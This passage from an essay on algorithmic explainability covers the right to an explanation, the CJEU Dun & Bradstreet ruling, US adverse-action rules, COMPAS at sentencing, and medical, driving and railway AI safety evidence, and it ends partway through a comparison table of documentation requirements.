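She therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people contest a decision or object to the rule itself. A causal explanation describes what people can generally do to get the result they want, such as adopting habits that make borrowers more likely to repay. Neither has to reconstruct an individual decision in detail. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm that estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, and might get a demand to repay benefits they had correctly received while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their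 own case.

The fifth premise faces a dilemma because a simple explanation may be too crude to use, while a detailed one may be too hard for most people to follow and too expensive to tailor to each of them. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free expert help. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, people received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. A caseworker who sees many files can also notice a pattern of mistakes that no single claimant would.

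How much explanation she requires depends on the use, as it does in the proposal to balance explainability against capacity. The right to an explanation does not apply where the stakes are low. Where they are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to learn how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, a more abstract account may be enough, provided it leaves the competitors on an equal footing. She also considers what alternatives people have, so an applicant needs more detail if every bank uses the same scoring model than if banks use different ones.

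Given the evidence about post-hoc methods, I think the weakest premise is that explainability reduces learning capacity. Vredenburgh suggests that an institution could make decisions with a complex model and explain them with simpler rules that approximate the model.

 

Suppose the simpler rules used to explain a lender's model agree with it on 95% of 10,000 applicants. For the other 500, the rules give the opposite decision. Any of these applicants who were refused would receive an explanation implying that the lender should have approved them, and they could not tell whether the model or the explanation was wrong. Vredenburgh accepts that some decision processes can be described only by somewhat inaccurate rules, and she would exclude some of these processes where the stakes are high.

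Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions. In their view, explanations can be important, but a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted (summarised in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*). Someone who wants a wrong decision reversed may get more from a quick appeal to a competent official than from an explanation of the model. Vredenburgh partly agrees, saying that an explanation is useless to a claimant who cannot appeal, but she adds that people also need to know whether an appeal is worth making.

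### Human decisions are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard, and worry that regulators will demand more of algorithms than people can give. They review evidence that people often have poor insight into their own decisions. For example, a loan officer may sincerely attribute a refusal to an applicant's debts when the applicant's accent made the difference. Zerilli and colleagues still want algorithms to be explained, but through reasons like those people give each other rather than descriptions of a model's internal structure.

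This objection does little to weaken Vredenburgh's argument, which also covers human bureaucracies. If officials' decisions are opaque, they owe people better explanations too. Some legal systems already require such explanations. In the UK, for example, an employer must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks and meets the legal conditions.

A biased model can harm every applicant, while a biased officer harms only those whose applications reach that officer's desk. But an auditor can test a model by giving it two applications that differ in a single detail and comparing the results. This test is harder to run on an officer, who will recognise the second application after just reading the first.

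### Reasons produced afterwards

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Babic and Cohen doubt that explaining a black box gives people what they were promised. They call the leading explanation methods "insincere-by-design" because a second algorithm produces the reasons after the model has decided. Several different explanations may fit the same decision, so an applicant who acts on one of them may not get the loan next time. People also can't use a made-up reason to judge whether the decision deserves blame. Babic and Cohen would rather use interpretable models where appropriate and be open that this sometimes reduces accuracy.

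Their criticism applies most clearly to a simple model that imitates the black box, and less to a counterfactual, which the lender can check on the real model. The people who chose the data, the cut-off and the model usually deserve the blame, and they can give their actual reasons for those choices, however hard the model is to read.

### Judging the criteria instead

Robbins goes further and denies that post-hoc explanations have any ethical value. He argues that in a choice such as hiring, people have to evaluate the criteria themselves. A committee member who wants to count publications can defend that criterion when a colleague objects, whereas a post-hoc method may list "publications" as an important feature but gives no justification for using it. Robbins compares using such a method to asking an outside committee to guess, from the list of candidates and the name of the winner, what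 the real committee had in mind.

He also doubts that such a method would expose discrimination. A lender is unlikely to give its model a column for race, but the model could reconstruct race from address, name and other details. An explanation in familiar terms won't reveal that combination if it makes no sense to people. He concludes that developers should avoid black boxes where interpretability matters.

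This implies that a lender should examine its criteria before it uses the model on anyone. Such a review could remove a bad criterion for all applicants at once, which is better than leaving each of them to discover it. But a lender can also apply a good criterion to false facts. Counting debts is reasonable, and no review of that rule will reveal that one applicant's file still lists a loan they repaid last year. The applicant would spot the error immediately if the lender told them that the debt was decisive. Robbins is mainly concerned with users who must decide whether to accept an output. His argument is much weaker against explanations that help the person affected find a mistake, as long as those explanations are true of the model.

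### Gaming and trade secrets

People who know a rule can exploit it. If a ranking of universities counts sports facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can rise in the ranking by building a gym, without making its students better off. Vredenburgh replies that causal explanations reduce the problem, because they encourage people to change what really produces the outcome.

If a lender's model relies on a poor stand-in for risk, an applicant could follow excellent advice about repaying loans and still fail the lender's test. The lender can do better by choosing details that people can't easily change without also changing their risk. Someone who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan is not cheating. Fraud detection is harder because the lender has to keep some of the warning signs secret.

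Companies also object that an explanation would give away a trade secret. In Europe, that objection reached the highest court.

### The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

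The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted the company's answer. CK sued again, and an expert advised the Viennese court that the company should hand over the formula, her value for each factor and a year of other scores for comparison.

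The EU Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step meets that standard, but a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

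If a company claims that information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

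The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear, plausible explanation would not comply if the model did not follow it. A lender that cannot find a true and intelligible explanation can no longer plead that its model is too complicated, although the judges did not ban black-box models. CK's interest in the contract was worth only €10 a month, but the judges did not treat that as a reason to give her a less detailed explanation.

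### One refusal explained in three ways

Take again the lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the applicant whose heavy debt and seasonal income gave a risk of 40%. Suppose now that the lender has made a mistake. The applicant has a permanent job but took three months of unpaid leave to care for a parent, and the lender's software classed the gap as seasonal work. The lender could send any of these explanations:

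| Type | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Formula | Risk = 4 + 8D + 28DS = 40, where D is 1 for heavy debt and S is 1 for seasonal income |
| Ranked factors | 1. Level of debt. 2. Pattern of income. |
| Counterfactual | "We classed your income as seasonal. With a steady income and the same debt, your risk would have been 12% and we would have approved the loan." |

An applicant with enough patience could use this formula to see that S should be 0 and work out that their risk should be 12%. But the formula is short only because the invented model uses two details. The same error would be almost impossible to find in a formula with 10,700 weights, and the Court has said that sending a complex formula is not enough.

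The ranked factors are true but would probably mislead the applicant, who might spend a year paying off debt because it comes first. The list does not show that the lender thinks they are a seasonal worker, although they could find this out by asking for a copy of their data. The ruling does not discuss ranked lists, but a bare list would probably fall short because it names the data without describing how the lender used them. The Court says in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that people must be able to understand both which data were used and how.

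With the counterfactual, the applicant can send in an employment contract and ask the lender to decide again. The Court expressly said that a national court could accept this type of explanation. But the lender could have written, just as truthfully, that the applicant would have qualified with less debt, which would have hidden the mistake. To help someone contest a decision, an explanation should cover each detail that could have changed the result by itself.

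A counterfactual explanation is less helpful to someone who disputes the rule behind a decision. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's work is seasonal, the record is accurate, and most seasonal workers in the area are migrants. The applicant can learn from the counterfactual that a steady income would have secured the loan, but not why the lender counts seasonal work or whether the rule treats migrants unfairly. To find that out, they need the lender's reasons and figures on many applicants, and an explanation of a single output contains neither.

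### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in the 2023 SCHUFA case, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. People affected by a deployer's decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This covers decisions based on the system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it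 harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

In the example, a loan officer who refused the applicant after reading the 40% score would have to explain what part the score played. That explanation could reveal what a counterfactual about the model leaves out, for example that the officer refuses everyone above 20% without looking further. In that case the human review adds nothing, and the applicant has good reason to ask for a genuine review.

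### Refused credit in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must tell an applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

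The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see their relevance, as might happen with the age of the applicant's car. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

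Ranked factors are therefore enough in the United States, and lenders have some freedom in ranking them. The CFPB accepts at least two methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or below the average of all applicants. Consider the applicant who scored 1 on the five-line scorecard, with invented averages for the two groups:

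| Factor | Applicant | People who just qualified | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 45 | 15 |
| Debt | −14 | −8 | 6 | −10 | 4 |
| Repayments | −15 | −3 | 12 | −4 | 11 |

The first method lists repayments at the top, and the second lists income. Both are lawful, and both describe a model that anyone can read. The first is more useful to this applicant, who could qualify by reducing their debt and repayments but would need a large pay rise to qualify through income alone.

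On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, along with one on algorithmic scores in hiring, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency's position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking reasons on a sample form if they did not match the real ones. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency said that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

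Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, even though the agency has withdrawn the guidance. When it did so, Diane Thompson of NCLC, a centre for consumer law, said, "The law is still the law." The Act, the regulation and the official interpretation have never contained an exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot identify the factors behind a refusal still cannot comply.

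Applicants can now do less with those reasons, however. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes a rule that the CFPB issued in April 2026, effective 21 July. The rule leaves the notices unchanged but removes the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking practice that fell more heavily on a protected group. An applicant who learns that their address counted against them would now have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, unless they can rely on another law, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages. A fair-housing group has asked a federal court to set the rule aside.

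Outside credit, the requirement is weaker. The second circular (Federal Register, 2024) notes that employers, landlords and insurers must also notify anyone they act against because of a credit report. But the CFPB points out that telling someone a report played a part differs from giving the specific reasons for a decision.

### A secret score at sentencing

Courts have accepted less explanation when far more was at stake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, which rated him a high risk. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not contest the score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it.

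The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the information behind the score, which came from his answers and public records, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The report that contains the score must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some researchers had questioned whether such scores wrongly rate more minority offenders as high risk.

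Checking the inputs would let a defendant correct a conviction recorded by mistake, which is useful, especially with more than 130 inputs. But a defendant with an accurate record could not argue that the score gives too much weight to age without knowing that weight. From the warnings, the judge learns to be careful but not how far the score is wrong in the case at hand. Input checks and warnings fall well short of Vredenburgh's test, which is strictest where an institution inflicts serious harm.

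The secrecy also could not be justified as a way to get better predictions. Disclosure would have taken away a commercial advantage from the company, but the score would have been just as accurate.

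## Safety: explanation or proven reliability?

A borrower can use an explanation to contest a refused loan, but patients and train passengers need mistakes such as a wrong treatment or a missed signal to be prevented. An explanation protects them only if it makes these mistakes rarer, and thorough testing might do that more directly.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for testing. Structural engineers can explain nearly every choice they make in building a bridge because they know what makes bridges stand or fall, but London argues that medicine is rarely like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is certain why it helps. They rely on evidence that these drugs work.

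Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer, and died more often, than those in the comparison group.

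London concludes that hospitals should not put explainability before accuracy where medical knowledge of causes is poor. Suppose a readable model misses 12% of tumours and a black box misses 10% (the figures are invented). Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the readable model would miss 20 more than the black box.

He argues that hospitals should use each model only for tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to test each model on data from varied settings and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals to keep checking it after that.

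Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of current explanation methods, which they say can mislead a doctor about an individual patient. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous validation, both where the model was built and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a later comparison that supports their doubts, in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

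Heat maps can still help developers. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of models that looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The maps showed that many models relied on details outside the lungs, such as the label on images from portable machines, which staff tend to use for sicker patients. Unlike a doctor who has one map of one patient, a developer looking for a suspicious pattern across thousands of images can tolerate some bad maps.

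### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts why the team rejected its most accurate models, neural networks. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

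The team had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 25% die without it (again, invented figures). A model that predicts a 5% risk will also be right about the held-back patients, because they had intensive care too. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because of that prediction, their risk rises to 25%. More testing on old records would not have revealed this danger, because the prediction would have kept matching the records.

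The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they could not know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received extra care, in which case the networks might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

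Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a readable model much like the explainable boosting machines that did well in tests on tabular data. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case they gave up no accuracy for readability. The model again learned the asthma pattern, and it also predicted lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana told Sean Sylvia of the *North Carolina Medical Journal* that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use.

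London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and became dangerous only if someone used it to decide who needed that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, largely agrees, since he considers the original model right for a health insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it. The two differ over how to discover the problem. A trial of the kind London recommends would probably have exposed it, but only through the deaths of patients the hospital had sent home. The project team discovered it without anyone having to be harmed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers training the models found the rule surprising and asked the doctors about it at the next meeting, and the doctors worked out the likely reason.

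Reading a model has limits as a safety check, though. The asthma rule stood out because even people without medical training would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers might have accepted an equally misleading pattern involving a blood protein they had no strong expectations about. A readable model makes misleading patterns easier to find, but a developer still needs trials to catch the ones that look reasonable.

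### How a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and still finds a reason to want explanations. Like Fazelpour, he looks at the accuracy of the person and the model together, which one can write as

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and r is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects. Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time, and a doctor follows 80% of its correct advice and corrects 40% of its mistakes. Their joint accuracy is 76%. With a readable model that is right only 85% of the time, the same doctor might follow 92% of the correct advice and correct 60% of the mistakes. Joint accuracy would be 87%, even though the model itself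 is less accurate.

These figures are invented, but Buijsman cites experiments in which people made poor use of good advice. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one and spent less time on the task.

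People therefore both ignore good advice and follow bad advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to oversee a system can also decline. After routinely working with AI, endoscopists detected less without it.

Explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that people usually perform little or no better when researchers show them which features mattered or give them counterfactuals. He points out that participants in these studies didn't understand the models any better either, so the studies are weak evidence about how real understanding would affect performance. This reading is fair, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he could attribute any failure to a poor explanation.

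His better evidence comes from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the advice easier to check. People then relied less on wrong advice and performed better overall. He also accepts that, because his argument rests on outcomes, it gives no reason to reject an opaque model that leads to better final decisions.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

For *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians in 13 US states. The 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right about 73% of the time without help. They then saw a model's ratings, and a randomly chosen half also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas the model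 had used (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The table combines Malcom and Smith's figures with a figure from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) for biased advice with explanations.

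| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps prevented little of the harm, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Each clinician had to infer a faulty rule from a coloured patch on one patient's X-ray, whereas specialists in the pneumonia project had time to discuss a rule written in words. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on heat maps at the bedside, but much weaker evidence against developers reading a model's rules before they release it.

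*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

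The relative ability of people and AI made a large difference. In one set of experiments, people did two tasks with help from an AI system that was right 73% of the time. They identified 81% of birds correctly by themselves and 90% with the AI. They judged only 55% of hotel reviews correctly by themselves and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a human check is weakest where the model is much better than the person, which is also where a hospital has most to gain from using the model.

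Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone now use AI agents to keep a similar analysis up to date. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, since the systems that gave explanations may have differed in other ways.

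An explanation can produce such a gain without helping people recognise the AI's mistakes. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 63.9% without explanations and 67.2% with them. People would do better because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right, and they would reach 80% if they always agreed with it.

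This effect is dangerous when the advice is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to its answer 34% of the time if it gave no citation and 77% if it gave one. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, the share who resisted its advice fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one. A citation can persuade as an explanation does, even though it does not show how the model reached its answer. The answers with citations may also have been more convincing for other reasons.

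Other recent trials have found small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but the physicians and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

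Explanations also affect different readers differently. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. A trial also has to include wrong advice to test safety. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but all the advice they saw was correct.

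### Giving the model a different task

If people are poor at checking a model's conclusions, a hospital can use the model to suggest tests rather than to reach a conclusion. Buijsman describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. Clinicians run the tests and make the diagnosis themselves, so they can explain it from the test results even if the model's reasons for its suggestions are obscure.

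He also describes a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and an AI system read it independently, and the hospital did further tests if either reading suggested cancer. This saved a lot of work and found more cancers. The radiologist could not defer to the AI, and nobody diagnosed cancer from the AI's reading alone.

In another of his examples, a health insurer lets a model approve claims but never reject them. Employees examine the remaining claims without seeing any AI advice, so someone can explain every rejection. The model's mistakes can still do harm under these arrangements. The sepsis system may fail to suggest the right test, and a false alarm in screening puts a healthy person through anxiety and more procedures. Hospitals and insurers therefore need evidence of how often the model is wrong.

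### Waymo's average and its construction zones

Driverless cars are a simpler test of the case for reliability, because the system controls the car without a human driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

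On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

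Waymo's crash record is strong evidence about its safety in ordinary driving. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance could plausibly change the 180 by about 26 either way, so the true reduction in injury crashes would be between about 79% and 85%, if the comparison with human drivers is fair.

The same record is almost useless for judging how safely the cars handle freeway closures. If one mile in 100,000 ran through a closure, the cars covered 2,700 such miles. Human drivers in this example would have 0.01 injury crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there, we would expect only 0.1, and the overall 82% would not change. The November incidents would not change that figure either, because a count of injury crashes leaves out mistakes that hurt nobody.

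To repair the fault, engineers need to know which part of the system failed. The cameras might have missed the cones. The system might have detected them but given more weight to a map that showed an open road, or it might have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic. Each fault would need a different repair, and crash statistics can't show which one occurred. If engineers have the sensor recordings and the output of each stage, they can find out by replaying the incident and changing one thing at a time. They don't need to explain every weight in the network.

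They would then have to test the fix, since a convincing diagnosis may be wrong. A company may also find a fault before it has a fix. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that one of Waymo's two recalls had no fix yet.

### What safety regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses explainability to help decide which software it regulates. Under US law, a program that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the program. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption, so the X-ray models in Jabbour's experiment would be devices however well their developers explained them.

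A black box that fails this test can still reach the market, but its developer generally has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The law treats a clinician's ability to check the advice as a partial substitute for the regulator's own review. Judging by the experiments with clinicians, though, a clinician may have everything they need to review a recommendation and still accept a bad one, so a developer who relies on the exemption would do well to test whether clinicians actually catch errors.

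The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants both explanations and evidence of reliability. Its first guidance on machine learning, published in December 2021, covers systems that assist people. Developers have to show that they controlled the data and the training, and give users explanations suited to their work. EASA accepts that a developer may be unable to explain the model's inner workings well enough, and then looks for other ways to limit the remaining risk, such as a conventional backup that takes over when the model's output looks wrong.

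*Intelligence artificielle* (2023), by the French railway safety authority EPSF, lists EASA's guidance among its sources but separates the demand for explanation from the demand for proven reliability more sharply than EASA does. The document is a first set of ideas, not a binding rule, and EPSF admits that it has no expertise in machine learning. The document distinguishes models that act without a person, such as one that reads signals for a driverless train, from models that advise a person, such as one that looks for cracks in rails.

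When a model acts without a person, its developer has to demonstrate how often each output is right, and on time, under stated conditions of use. EPSF gives the example of a camera system that classifies what is on the track. The train brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, so confusing a tree with a rock does no harm. If the system reports a clear track, the train continues, and if it reports smoke, the train accelerates to avoid stopping beside a fire. Safety therefore depends on how often those two reports are right, which a single accuracy figure for all the categories would not show.

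For the worst accidents, a record of good performance is rarely enough to prove a system safe, because the required failure rates can be extremely low. Under EU railway rules, a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophic accident should normally happen no more than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, a developer would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand trains running day and night about 340 years. The developer can apply a less strict target if it shows that the existing level of safety will not fall. EPSF also assesses the whole train, so other sensors and safeguards can compensate for some of the model's errors.

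Even a well-tested model can become unreliable when conditions change, for example if a railway installs signals with a new frame or a camera sits behind a windscreen with a different tint. EPSF therefore asks operators to monitor whether the model's training still matches the conditions on the line.

EPSF says that, in some dangerous situations, a person advised by a model should have an understandable explanation of the output, training in the model's limits and an independent way to check the output. These measures don't help an inspector when the model misses a crack and raises no alert, because the inspector has nothing to question. Testing is needed to measure how often the model misses cracks in this way.

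EPSF wants investigators to be able to replay what the model did and explain the output that contributed to an accident. For now, this means the model must stop learning once it enters service and the train must record the model's inputs. Investigators can take weeks and call in specialists, while an operator may have to judge an output at once. Before the full inquiry, a third group has to decide quickly whether the model might have contributed to the accident and whether other trains using it should stop running.

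## Documenting limits and required expert intervention

A track inspector or loan officer who must judge a model's output on the spot has no time to investigate the model. They depend on the developer's documentation, and especially on whether it covers where the model is likely to be wrong and when a qualified person must take over.

### What to write down

For the lender's larger model, with its 10,700 weights, the developer's notes might look like this (the entries are invented):

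| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Assessing applications for personal loans of €1,000 to €20,000 |
| Excluded uses | Mortgages, business loans, setting interest rates |
| People and conditions tested | 2,000 held-back loans from 2021 to 2024, only 60 of them to self-employed borrowers |
| Known failures | Treats a gap for unpaid leave as seasonal work; wrong about 15 of the 60 self-employed borrowers |
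| Explanations available | Counterfactuals, which staff confirm by rerunning the model; a set of short rules that imitates it |
| Faithfulness | Counterfactuals are exact; the short rules agree with the model on 95% of applications |
| Expert intervention | A loan officer decides if confidence is below 85% or the applicant is self-employed |

The numbers make these notes usable. A loan officer cannot act on a warning that the model "may be less accurate for some groups". If the note reports 15 mistakes in 60 cases for self-employed people, the officer knows that the error rate for this group is probably between 16% and 37%, so the model should not decide their applications alone.

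### Model cards, fact sheets and the AI Act

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a card of one or two pages with every trained model. The card lists the model's intended and unsuitable uses and reports its performance separately for different groups and conditions. Developers widely adopted the format, but it has no section for post-hoc explanations or for when a person takes over.

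*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a similar document for explanation methods. It covers what a method works on, how people use it, how well its explanations serve them, its security risks, and how it has been tested. The developer also lists the method's assumptions, such as independence between features. That entry would matter to a lender using SHAP, whose results depend on how it treats correlated features. Sokol and Flach also want the sheet to warn readers when an explanation is not causal, and to distinguish the method in theory from its software implementation, since the code can lack a good property that the method has in theory.

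The EU's AI Act requires some documentation for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Under Article 13, the developer must give the deployer instructions that include the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Annex IV lists what goes in the technical file that the developer keeps for the authorities.

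| Item | Model card | Explainability fact sheet | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Intended and unsuitable uses of the model | Intended uses of the explanation method | Intended purpose, risks from foreseeable misuse |
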